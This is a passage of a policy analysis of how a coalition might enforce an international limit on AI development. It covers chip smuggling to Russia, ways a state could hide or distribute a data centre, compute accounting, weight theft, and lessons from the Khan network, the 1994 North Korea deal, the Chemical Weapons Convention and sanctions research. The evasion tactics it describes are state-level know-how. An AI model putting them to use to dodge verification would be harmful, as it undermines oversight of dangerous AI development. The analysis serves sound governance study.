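American court records describe some of the methods. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) summarises prosecutions against 14 people. Prosecutors say a Houston warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with an invented brand name. In another case, the server maker Super Micro counted 2,107 servers at a customer's site, but prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real machines had gone to China. They also describe a recording in which a broker and others use a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a government inspection. The broker has pleaded guilty to four counts.

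Most of the other allegations have not been tested at trial. But if they are accurate, counting servers is a poor way to inspect a data centre. Inspectors would need to switch the machines on and run a calculation that only genuine chips could finish in time.

Russia uses similar middlemen. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found in customs data that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. More than 300 companies, from countries including the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China, had supplied the products. Most had done so only once, so blacklisting a supplier after its first sale achieves little.

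The sum is small by the standards of the AI industry. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, it would buy roughly 3,500 H100s, while the largest data centres that year had more than 100,000. The shipments must have contained fewer than 3,500 H100s, because the total covers many kinds of product and smugglers charge a premium. Customs records may be incomplete, however. RBC-Ukraine also cites an investigation by the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus, which found that shell companies had been sending H100s and the newer H200s to Russia through China.

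Even so, at the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 3,500 H100s would exceed MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in less than four days. Reaching 10²⁶, the scale of the largest American training runs in 2025, would take about 11 months. The controls have probably kept Russia well behind the leaders, but they have not kept it below the level that MIRI considers safe.

### Could an outsider still build superintelligence?

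MIRI says denial, inspections and the threat of further action would make going it alone "a visible, difficult, losing bet". Its claim about manufacturing is well supported, because nobody outside the coalition could quickly replace ASML and TSMC. Its larger claim, that an outsider could not build superintelligence, also depends on the chips holdouts already have and how much computation superintelligence requires.

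A non-party would keep the chips it already had when the agreement began. MIRI expects this stock to shrink as chips fail and become obsolete, but obsolescence is mainly a commercial problem. A government that was not trying to sell AI services could run a machine like Yandex's Chervonenkis, a supercomputer from 2021, until it broke. A state that saw the agreement coming would also have time to stockpile chips.

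The computation needed for a given level of capability also keeps falling, by about a factor of three each year according to Scher and colleagues, mostly because of better algorithms. At that rate, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. To give the same protection, the threshold for monitored clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and two after two years. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed sevenfold by itself.

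The agreement would restrict such research among members but could not bind a non-party. MIRI replies that a state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. This argument has some merit because researchers test new training methods by training models, so they need chips to find ways of using fewer chips. But a holdout would start with everything others had already published and could use existing AI models to help with the research.

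Denial therefore protects the coalition for years but not permanently, and it works best if it starts early. MIRI says that waiting makes a breakaway project harder to prevent. Denial might work for a long time against North Korea, which would start with very little hardware. Russia has more chips and better access to smugglers, so the coalition could be less confident that denial would work there.

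### Models that already exist

Chip controls cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. Developers have published the weights of many models (the numbers that training produces), and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The best of these models are Chinese and only some months behind the leading American ones. One is GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to analyse the July break-in.

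Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent the use of such models. They propose limiting how much further the models may be trained, but this too would bind only members. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Even a very large model fits on one or two servers, which fall within the 16-chip exemption.

A state could also steal a model that its developer never released. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that it could take many years to secure weights against the most capable states. North Korea's hackers have been stealing from well-defended companies for a decade, though AI developers may protect their weights better than cryptocurrency exchanges protect their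 funds.

A holdout that steals a model avoids the training run and most of the obstacles described so far. But it can only steal what somebody else has built, so if the leading powers stopped short of superintelligence, there would be no superintelligence to steal. The danger would be that a stolen model was good enough at AI research to help the holdout build a more capable one.

The case for denial is much weaker when the aim is to keep AI out of weapons. Morales (2026), in *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia*, reports that Nvidia chips have been found in the wreckage of Russian drones and cruise missiles. The wreckage contained Jetson modules, which are small boards for robots and cameras and cost a tiny fraction of what a data centre does. An army needs only one such board per drone to run the kind of small vehicle-recognition model described earlier.

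Hackers can likewise work with a downloaded model or someone else's account. A shortage of chips would limit how many copies of a large model they could run at once, which might make an attack smaller but would not stop it. Governments that justify chip controls mainly as a defence against drones and hacking will probably be disappointed, even if the controls keep a holdout away from the frontier.

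### Finding a hidden data centre

The best time to find a secret data centre is before it opens, while its owners are still buying equipment. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings, because fewer than 20 factories make AI chips. Investigators can compare a factory's output with its sales records and the chips that buyers have declared. They can also look for purchases of the transformers, cooling equipment and fast network cables that a large site needs.

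A running site needs a steady supply of electricity, almost all of which turns into heat. Commercial satellites can see substations and transmission lines, and thermal cameras can pick up the warm exhaust. Burying the cables would eventually hide them, but the digging would be slow and visible to satellites. A builder might instead take over a factory that already uses a lot of power. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting aluminium smelters for this reason, although a non-party would be unlikely to let the inspectors in.

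The next table shows how these clues weaken as a site gets smaller. The training times and satellite image ratings come from Scher and colleagues, with the times extended to 10²⁶ operations. The power figures are scaled from Scher and Thiergart's estimate for 5,000 chips.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 120 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | Very useful |
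| 10,000 | 12 MW | 1 day | 4 months | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | 12 days | 3 years | Unreliable |
| 100 | 0.12 MW | 4 months | 32 years | Little use |

These times assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic used in the earlier estimate of four years for 16 chips.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a site with 5,000, which would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. The limit of reliable detection may lie between these sizes. A hidden site of 5,000 chips could repeat the largest training runs of 2025 in about eight months.

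A state could also build several small sites and connect them. Training across distant data centres is slower because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but researchers keep reducing the amount of data that has to be sent. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. They note that a government determined to break an agreement could afford this even if splitting up the work added 30% to the cost.

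Such a site would be fairly easy to hide in Russia, which has plenty of heavy industry and is one of the world's largest producers of bitcoin. Bitcoin miners fill warehouses with hot, power-hungry computers, and from above these buildings look much like data centres. In North Korea, where blackouts are common, a building that draws a steady 6 megawatts might attract more attention. But the government has decades of experience building underground and could put the site beside a hydroelectric dam.

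People may be the best source of information about the smallest sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three depend on equipment in or around the chips, much of which engineers have yet to build or test properly. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with staff, all of which governments could use now. The paper treats satellite images only as a supplement.

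How well these methods work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. An engineer in Moscow could emigrate and talk, as Soviet weapons scientists did. A North Korean engineer would find it much harder to leave and might fear for relatives who stayed behind. Interviews require the government to admit the interviewers, so they would help catch a member that cheats but not a state that had refused to join.

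### How the Khan network got round nuclear controls

Governments have tried to deny other states nuclear technology for much longer than they have tried to deny them advanced chips. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreeing on common export rules. Rival powers can therefore cooperate to keep technology from other states even during a cold war.

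The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan found ways around such rules. From 1972 to 1975 he worked for a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, along with the names of Urenco's suppliers. Pakistan then bought components instead of complete machines. European companies sold it steel tubes and electrical inverters, often legally, because the export lists did not yet cover many individual parts.

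Khan later turned the same contacts into a business and sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. By the time of the Libyan deal, his network no longer needed European factories for everything. A Malaysian company made thousands of components, which it said it thought were for the oil and gas industry, and a front company in Dubai shipped them. American and British intelligence agencies had been watching the network, and in October 2003 officials intercepted a ship carrying some of the parts to Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later.

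AI chip smugglers could copy the front companies and false paperwork, and the American prosecutions suggest that some already have. The Malaysian factory would be much harder to copy, because no workshop can make an H100 the way a good machine shop can make centrifuge parts from a drawing. Smugglers would have to divert finished chips from factories that the coalition could watch.

In other respects chips are easier to smuggle than centrifuges. Nvidia sells them by the million to ordinary businesses, whereas few legitimate customers want a uranium centrifuge. Chips also work as soon as someone plugs them in. Libya received a lot of equipment from Khan but never enriched uranium with it. A state that bought smuggled chips would need good engineers too, but it could start with software that anyone can download.

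### How inspectors caught North Korea in 1992

North Korea admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992, seven years after it joined the NPT. It told them it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams, far too little for a bomb. The inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and sent the samples to laboratories abroad.

One isotope of plutonium slowly decays into the element americium. Reprocessing removes the americium, so analysts can use the amount that has built up since to work out when the plutonium was last separated. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium's composition also did not match that of the waste it had supposedly come from.

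American satellite images then pointed to two sites where North Korea might have hidden the missing waste. The IAEA asked to visit them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. The inspectors had shown that the declaration was false, but without access to the two sites they could not work out how much plutonium North Korea had. American intelligence thought North Korea might have enough for one or two bombs.

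A training run leaves no such residue. The chips look the same afterwards, and their owners can copy the model to a drive and delete the logs. Scher and Thiergart describe a partial substitute called compute accounting. A data centre records every job its chips run, and inspectors repeat a sample of those jobs to check the records. They then add up the hours to see whether the unaccounted chip time is enough for a forbidden training run. This could expose a member that lied about its known chips, much as the americium exposed North Korea, but it would reveal nothing about a site unknown to the inspectors.

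North Korea later showed how much it could hide from satellites. In November 2010 it showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a new enrichment hall at Yongbyon, which his hosts said contained 2,000 centrifuges. American officials had suspected for years that North Korea was trying to enrich uranium, and satellites regularly photographed Yongbyon, but nobody outside the country had publicly identified the plant before Hecker's visit. A few thousand AI chips would easily fit in a building that size, although they would use much more electricity than the centrifuges.

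## Benefits for members and trade bans on outsiders

A coalition that controls the supply of advanced chips can withhold them or offer them as an inducement, a benefit that a state gets for joining or complying. Some inducements are standing club rules that give a benefit to every member and no outsider, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Others are benefits that a coalition negotiates with one reluctant government. The best-known example is the 1994 deal in which the United States promised North Korea oil and two nuclear reactors.

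A club rule needs a benefit that members can withhold from outsiders. Holdouts gain the added safety of an AI limit without joining, so the coalition has to reserve another benefit for members, such as trade. Adding this benefit raises *B* in the earlier formula, which gives a state more reason to join but does less to stop it from cheating after it joins.

A government's incentive to join a club also depends on who has already joined. Suppose a government would lose 10 by joining, through inspections and lost opportunities, and its trade in the restricted goods is worth 30. A trade ban makes joining worthwhile only once members account for more than a third of that trade. China's membership matters most for both Russia and North Korea.

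### Chemical trade with non-parties

The CWC's negotiators sorted dangerous chemicals into three schedules according to how useful they are for weapons and for industry. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter Rautenbach and Kumar prepared for the OPCW, sets out what members may sell to non-member states.

| Schedule | Examples | Sales to non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Banned since 29 April 1997 |
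| 2 | Thiodiglycol (textile dyeing), DMMP (flame retardant) | Allowed with a certificate until 29 April 2000, banned since |
| 3 | Phosgene (plastics), triethanolamine (cosmetics, cement) | Allowed with a certificate |

Even members may trade Schedule 1 chemicals with each other only for research, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. They must give the OPCW 30 days' notice, and no member may hold more than a tonne for these purposes. The Schedule 2 ban covers purchases from non-parties as well as sales to them, but exempts weak mixtures and ordinary consumer goods. For Schedule 3, the buyer's government must certify that nobody will use the chemicals for weapons or pass them on, and must name the end users.

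The strictest rules therefore apply to the chemicals with the smallest civilian markets. Members gave up little trade by adopting the bans, but a state outside also loses little. Members were also slow to enforce the limits. The United States wrote them into its export regulations in May 1999, two years after it joined (Federal Register, 1999). In 2012, only 57% of members had full legislation on Schedule 2 trade with non-parties, according to the OPCW.

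### Why the American chemical industry wanted to join

Rautenbach and Kumar say these trade measures helped promote universal membership, but they offer no evidence. Membership grew from 87 states when the convention took effect to 193. However, many of the newcomers had almost no chemical industry, so a ban on Schedule 2 trade can hardly have been their main reason for joining.

The best evidence comes from the United States, which signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but still had not ratified it in April 1997, with the convention due to take effect on the 29th. In a letter read out in the Senate, 53 chief executives of large chemical companies warned that staying out could cost them hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales (Congressional Record (1997)). In remarks collected by the Acronym Institute, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright put the loss at $600 million and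 added that, outside the convention, the United States would have no inspectors and no seat on the governing board.

Smaller companies were less enthusiastic. At a Senate hearing on the *Chemical Weapons Convention* on 15 April, the US Business and Industrial Council objected that an inspection could cost a company up to $500,000 and expose its trade secrets. A vice president of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with 200 employees, supported the treaty's aim but feared that an inspector who watched one of the company's reactors would learn the temperatures, catalysts and ingredients that kept it in business. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department replied that companies could agree in advance what inspectors would see, and pointed out that if the United States stayed out of the treaty, its allies would have to restrict trade with it.

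The Senate approved ratification on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, five days before the deadline. The trade rule probably helped, because it gave a well-connected industry a reason to press for a quick vote. It is harder to say that the rule decided the outcome, because the industry exported more than $60 billion of chemicals a year and even Albright's figure was only about 1% of that. Frederick Webber, who led the Chemical Manufacturers Association, said his members had worked for a treaty for 20 years and supported it because it was right. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested another motive, that the industry hoped to sell more chemicals to countries like Iran.

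More importantly, Congress had voted in 1985 to stop producing chemical weapons and start destroying the old ones. The trade rule therefore hurried a government that had already given up the weapons and didn't have to persuade one that still wanted them.

Russia ratified that November. Supporters of the treaty had predicted that Moscow would not want to let the Americans write the OPCW's rules without it. Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian scientist who had exposed secret Soviet work on chemical weapons, told a senator the same thing. A seat on the body overseeing an AI limit might attract Moscow for the same reason. But opponents had predicted that Russia would ratify only if foreigners paid to destroy its stockpile, and foreign governments did pay part of the cost.

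### Why the last non-parties stayed out

Egypt has long refused to join the CWC while Israel stays outside the NPT. Israel has cited the threat from hostile neighbours. South Korea estimates that North Korea has between 2,500 and 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, which it would have to declare and destroy if it joined. These governments decide on military grounds, and they can still buy most industrial chemicals, including everything in Schedule 3. South Sudan, which became independent only in 2011 and has spent much of its existence in civil war, has probably stayed out through neglect.

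Syria also stayed out for 13 years after the Schedule 2 ban began. It joined in 2013, when it faced the threat of an American attack.

AI chips would give a coalition more leverage than these chemicals did, because they combine the danger of Schedule 1 chemicals with the commercial market of Schedule 3 chemicals. A state cut off from them would lose something its banks, hospitals and universities want. But the coalition's own exporters would also lose more, and they might lobby against the ban instead of for it. Moreover, the pressure in 1997 came from private companies that could threaten senators with layoffs at their plants, whereas the Russian state controls Sber, and North Korea has no independent exporters to lobby the government.

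### The nuclear technology bargain

The NPT offers its members a larger benefit. They keep their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the members that already have it promise to share it with the others.

But much of the same equipment can support a weapons programme. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a bomb needs about 90%. Yet well over half the work of enriching natural uranium to 90% goes into reaching the first 5%, so a country with a large civilian enrichment plant has already done most of that work. Used reactor fuel also contains plutonium, which a government can extract if it has a reprocessing plant.

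The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that civilian nuclear aid makes weapons programmes more likely, though other scholars dispute how strong the link is. Trager, Harack and colleagues noted in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that scholars believe some governments used the IAEA itself to learn technological secrets.

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was formed in response to India's first nuclear test, agreed to let its members sell India reactors and fuel without requiring it to join the NPT or give up its weapons. Members had strategic reasons for the exception, but it showed that a sufficiently important country could stay out of the treaty and eventually get the benefit of nuclear trade anyway.

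The Soviet Union got North Korea to join the NPT by offering to sell it power reactors, but inspections did not follow promptly. The Soviet Union collapsed without delivering the reactors. In 1994 the United States made a similar offer.

### The 1994 deal with North Korea

The Agreed Framework, signed in Geneva on 21 October 1994, followed a dispute over how much plutonium North Korea had produced. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, later said nobody was sure that North Korea would trade its nuclear programme for security, but that the idea was "possibly true, and worth testing" (interview quoted by Blakemore, History.com).

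| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring | Kept until December 2002 |
| North Korea later accounts for its past plutonium and dismantles the plants | Never reached |
| The United States supplies 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year | Largely kept, often late, until December 2002 |
| The United States arranges two light-water reactors by 2003 | Partly built, cancelled in 2006 |
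| Both move towards normal relations | Some contacts and eased sanctions, no embassies |

The freeze covered a small working reactor, a reprocessing plant and two much larger reactors under construction. The light-water reactors meant to replace them would have produced about 2,000 megawatts together. Operators have to shut down a light-water reactor to remove its fuel, which makes it harder to take plutonium unnoticed. North Korea would also have had to import the fuel. The oil was to make up for lost power until the first replacement reactor started.

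To carry out its side, the United States set up a consortium with Japan and South Korea in 1995 called the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO). GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a 1997 report by Congress's auditors, put the cost of the reactors at about $4 billion, with South Korea and Japan paying most of it. North Korea was to own the reactors and repay the loan without interest over 20 years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project*.

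KEDO delivered oil irregularly because it was short of money. U.S. senators heard at a 1998 hearing that it had delivered only 152,000 of that year's 500,000 tonnes and could not buy much more because it owed $47 million. It mostly caught up, and the GAO found that by July 1999 it had delivered 1.9 million tonnes since the start of the deal, at a cost of about $222 million.

The reactors fell much further behind. Workers did not start excavating the foundations until September 2001, and by the end of that year KEDO had spent over $745 million, according to its *Annual Report* (2002). North Korea caused some of the delay by withdrawing about half of its 185 workers in April 2000, during a dispute over contract terms. KEDO's contractor brought in some 430 Uzbeks to replace them. The company that had made the turbines for the South Korean model plant also refused to take part. The first reactor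 was unlikely to run before 2008, five years late, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

In October 2002 American officials said that North Korean diplomats had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. KEDO's board voted in November to stop the oil shipments. North Korea announced on 12 December that it would restart its frozen plants, expelled the inspectors at the end of the month, and declared on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. KEDO suspended work on the reactors in December 2003, withdrew its last workers in January 2006 and cancelled the project in May, five months before North Korea's first nuclear test.

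### Who broke it

KEDO blamed North Korea, which it said had not taken the steps its contract required. A 2006 Brookings account puts more weight on the unresolved dispute over inspections and on the George W. Bush administration, which openly disliked the reactor project.

The timing is evidence against blaming Bush for the enrichment programme. The encyclopedia article *Agreed Framework* quotes Joel Wit, who coordinated the deal for the State Department under President Bill Clinton, as saying that American officials knew about the cheating from 1998, before Bush took office in January 2001. The centrifuges that Siegfried Hecker saw in 2010 proved that North Korea had an enrichment programme, but not how far it had got by 2002.

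North Korea may nonetheless have meant to keep the bargain at first. By 1998 the oil was late, the reactors were years from completion and relations were still hostile, so the government might well have prepared an alternative because it doubted it would ever get its reward. It would have done the same if it had planned to cheat from the start, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell with confidence which explanation is right.

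The order of the steps made matters worse. According to NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, North Korea did not have to account for its past plutonium until a significant part of the reactor project was finished. Construction delays therefore postponed the inspections that might have reassured Congress, whose doubts made the project harder to fund.

The deal still limited North Korea's plutonium program. North Korea separated no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years, and its two large reactors decayed so badly that it never finished them. When KEDO stopped the oil shipments to punish North Korea for cheating with uranium, the plutonium freeze collapsed, and North Korea reprocessed the fuel that inspectors had been guarding. A coalition that caught a state breaking one part of an AI agreement could face the same choice between continuing to provide benefits despite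 the cheating and losing the state's compliance with the rest.

### Supervised computing as a reward

MIRI proposes letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. The founders would do most of the early monitoring, so a small country could join without paying for an intelligence service. Scher and colleagues list security as another possible benefit.

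In its notes on chip production, If Anyone Builds It describes a different benefit of joining: members could make and own AI chips without provoking a "protective response" from other states. This is also a threat, since the response might be an attack. A government like Russia's, which already owns chips, would probably notice the threat before the benefit.

Supervised computing avoids the worst problem with the nuclear bargain, which is that a country can expel the inspectors and keep its reactor, as North Korea did. The computing cluster stays in a member state, and the coalition can cut off a user in minutes. The coalition can also provide access in small amounts, by the hour if necessary, whereas North Korea had to wait for one very large reward that it never received.

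But Vladimir Putin warned in November about access that someone else can cut off. Terms that make the offer safer for the coalition also make it less valuable to Russia. Selling Russia chips to keep on its own territory under inspection would be more attractive to Russia but much riskier for the coalition. North Korea might care less about independence because it has so little computing power, but if its scientists worked on foreign computers, foreigners could see what they were working on.

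The offer would also compete with models that anyone can download. If a hospital in Moscow can run a good Chinese model on a local server, it gains little from a supervised one abroad. Computing power is easier to withhold than software, and even withholding a service can cut off more users than intended. In June 2026 an American order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of its models. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recounts. Excluding a whole country would be simpler, but its government could still rent access through a front company.

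### Import bans and certified countries

MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement. Otherwise, firms in those countries could undercut firms that had to pay for monitoring, and companies everywhere would lobby their governments to stay out.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* applies this idea to the superpowers. It proposes a coalition of middle powers that would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of their AI services. Penalties would increase as a state came closer to superintelligence. The rules would take effect once members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions, and the Union includes the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML.

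According to the proposal, membership should become more attractive as the coalition grows, until each superpower could isolate the other by joining first. The proposal has a caveat that this works only if it happens early, because a superpower that believed it was close to total victory might accept complete economic isolation for a while. Russia could join the coalition as a middle power and might welcome the chance to restrain the United States, but it would also have to restrain itself.

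Trager and colleagues propose starting with safety rules for civilian AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries, and certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified ones. Certified countries could also refuse to export chips to uncertified ones. The proposal is modeled on aviation, where a UN agency audits each country's safety oversight and the United States can ban airlines based in countries that fail.

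Trager and colleagues' cleverest suggestion is to certify only countries that impose these trade bans. Normally each government hopes others will bear the cost of punishing an offender. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would become the default. Trager and colleagues admit that if a few large markets left, others could follow one after another. They cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties with trade or finance provisions were more likely to achieve their aims. That is encouraging, though governments may write such provisions mostly into treaties they already intend to keep.

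Countries would first have to agree on what to certify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the jurisdictions regulate similar subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical threshold, which a training cap needs.

Trager and colleagues also leave out military AI, which is a bigger gap for preventing superintelligence. A country could earn a certificate for its companies while its army built any AI it liked. It is also unclear how far a supply chain extends. If a Russian oil company plans its drilling with GigaChat, customs officers would have to decide whether the oil counts as containing uncertified AI. A strict interpretation would amount to an embargo on most Russian exports, while a lenient one would barely affect Russia.

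### States with little left to lose

North Korea sells no AI services for other countries to ban, and it already cannot legally buy advanced chips. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and is another body that Trager and colleagues use as a model, has called for countermeasures against North Korea since 2011, but the country still does not comply.

Even an isolated government can care somewhat about market access. The European Union banned North Korea's airline, Air Koryo, on safety grounds in 2006. Four years later it allowed the airline to fly two recently acquired Russian airliners to Europe but kept the ban on its older planes. Air Koryo may have wanted new planes anyway, so this is only weak evidence that the ban influenced the purchase.

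A stronger reply is that poor and isolated states have more to gain from a payment. At the average price KEDO had paid by 1999, 500,000 tonnes of oil a year cost about $58 million. The GAO reported a KEDO consultant's estimate that this much oil was 45% of North Korea's annual need for heavy fuel oil. Few countries would give up a weapons programme for that sum, but the oil did help to keep North Korea from producing new plutonium for eight years. Club rules are therefore poorly suited to North Korea, and a negotiated payment is a better option.

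Russia has much more trade to lose than North Korea, and it wants relief from technology sanctions. The coalition could offer that relief if Russia joined. But governments imposed most of those sanctions because of the war in Ukraine, and many would refuse to lift them in return for a promise about AI.

### Helping a hostile army

Any useful AI system could also be useful to an army. A model that schedules deliveries to hospitals can also schedule deliveries to the front, and an inspector who sees the query may not know which one it is for. The Heritage Foundation raised a similar objection to the Chemical Weapons Convention, warning that sharing chemical technology would become a "Poison for Peace" programme.

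The 1994 negotiators faced this problem too. They chose heavy fuel oil partly because very little can be extracted from it for other purposes, and North Korea agreed to burn it at particular heating and power plants, where KEDO monitored consumption. State Department officials acknowledged some evidence that perhaps 5% had gone to unauthorised uses. Even perfect monitoring would not have removed the military benefit, because oil for power stations can free other fuel and money for the army.

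A coalition could follow that example by sharing results instead of computing power. Weather forecasts, new crop varieties and medicines would help ordinary North Koreans and be of limited use to a missile programme. The coalition could also offer food or fuel instead of AI benefits. Russia can already run capable models, so a supervised account would probably give its military little extra help but also be a weak reward.

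### Teaching others to hold out

If the coalition pays North Korea to join, other governments may delay joining, hoping to be paid too. North Korea learned that refusal could bring new offers. In February 2007, four months after its first nuclear test, five governments promised it aid worth up to a million tonnes of heavy fuel oil for shutting down and disabling some of the plants it had frozen in 1994.

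Other countries did not rush to copy North Korea after the Agreed Framework, and in 1995 the NPT's members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. But few of them had a plutonium programme to bargain with, and building one takes years and invites retaliation. A threat to build powerful AI is much easier to make. Any government with a data centre could announce an interest in superintelligence and wait for other countries to offer it benefits for holding back.

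Standard benefits for every member reduce this temptation, because a state gains nothing by waiting. If a special payment is unavoidable, the coalition could pay for equipment instead of promises. In 1993 Russia agreed to sell the United States 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons, diluted into reactor fuel, and it finished deliveries 20 years later. Each payment bought material that could no longer go into a bomb. Buying a holdout's AI chips would work in a similar way, provided the coalition paid less than the market price. Otherwise, smugglers could profit by bringing more chips into the country for resale to the coalition.

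## Sanctions and the powers that enforce or evade them

A government that turns down a coalition's benefits may still fear losing the trade it already has. A sanction is an economic or diplomatic penalty meant to change a state's conduct. It is part of *S*, the penalty after detection in the earlier formula. Governments can threaten sanctions before a state starts a forbidden programme, or impose them on a state already committed to one. Imposed sanctions, like those on North Korea, get most of the attention but are a poor guide to how well threatened sanctions can work.

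### How often sanctions work

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2008) made the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, which covers cases since the First World War. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning governments got what they wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. A case counted as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. By that standard, 70 of 204 cases (34%) succeeded. The rate was 51% for modest demands but 21% when the aim was to stop a military adventure.

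The political scientist Robert Pape disputed an earlier version of this count in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). That version listed 40 successes in 115 cases, but Pape accepted only five, a success rate of about 4%. Of the other 35, he thought that force had settled 18 and that the target had never made the concession in eight. He excluded six as ordinary trade disputes and found three impossible to judge.

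Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a success. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions could replace war, so he counted a case as a failure if military force settled it, even if sanctions had helped. A coalition enforcing an AI limit would probably combine sanctions with chip controls and military threats, so the looser standard, which credits sanctions for contributing to an outcome, suits it better. But neither standard can count cases where a government quietly drops a plan because it expects punishment.

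### Why successful threats are hard to see

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for cases in which the threat of sanctions deterred a state before any were imposed. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries acquiring certain nuclear technology. Governments could then estimate roughly what they would lose by pursuing a weapons programme. Those that depended on American trade or protection mostly held back, while the few that went ahead were inward-looking regimes that sanctions could barely hurt. This is a selection effect, meaning that the threat itself determines which states end up under sanctions.

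Suppose 20 governments are tempted to start weapons programmes. The threat of sanctions deters 14 of them. The other six start anyway, and imposed sanctions later stop one. Anyone who studied only those six would report a success rate of 17%, although the policy had prevented or ended 15 of the 20 programmes.

Nicholas Miller studied a worldwide sample of states from 1950 to 2000 and a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions. He found that sanctions had mostly failed once imposed, but that since the late 1970s states that depended on the United States had been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

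Other causes could explain part of that decline, since the NPT took effect in 1970 and the main nuclear suppliers tightened their export rules a few years later. So few new programmes began after 1980 that one or two more would also change the statistics noticeably.

Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), concludes that the threat of sanctions can stop a nuclear programme already under way if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. In 1975, for example, American officials warned South Korea that it could lose loans for a power reactor and damage the wider relationship if it bought a French reprocessing plant. Seoul cancelled the purchase in January 1976. Taiwan gave up similar work under American pressure in 1977, but Washington had to intervene again in 1988, after a Taiwanese scientist defected with evidence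 that the work had continued.

Governments do not always carry out such threats. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of its enrichment programme, but wanted Pakistan's help after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December. Defence Secretary Harold Brown said that Washington still objected to the programme but "we will now set that aside for the time being". The historian Hal Brands quotes the remark in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), a collection of reviews of nuclear research. The United States restored the aid, and Pakistan went on to build the bomb.

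A coalition that wants to limit AI should write its penalties into law before anyone starts a forbidden project, and make them hard to waive. MIRI points out that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. Under Miller's theory, those are the countries that a threat of sanctions should deter. But the United States has little left to threaten Russia and North Korea with, because it has already cut off most of its trade with them. China accounts for nearly all of North Korea's remaining trade and is Russia's largest trading partner.

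### Getting a committed state to bargain

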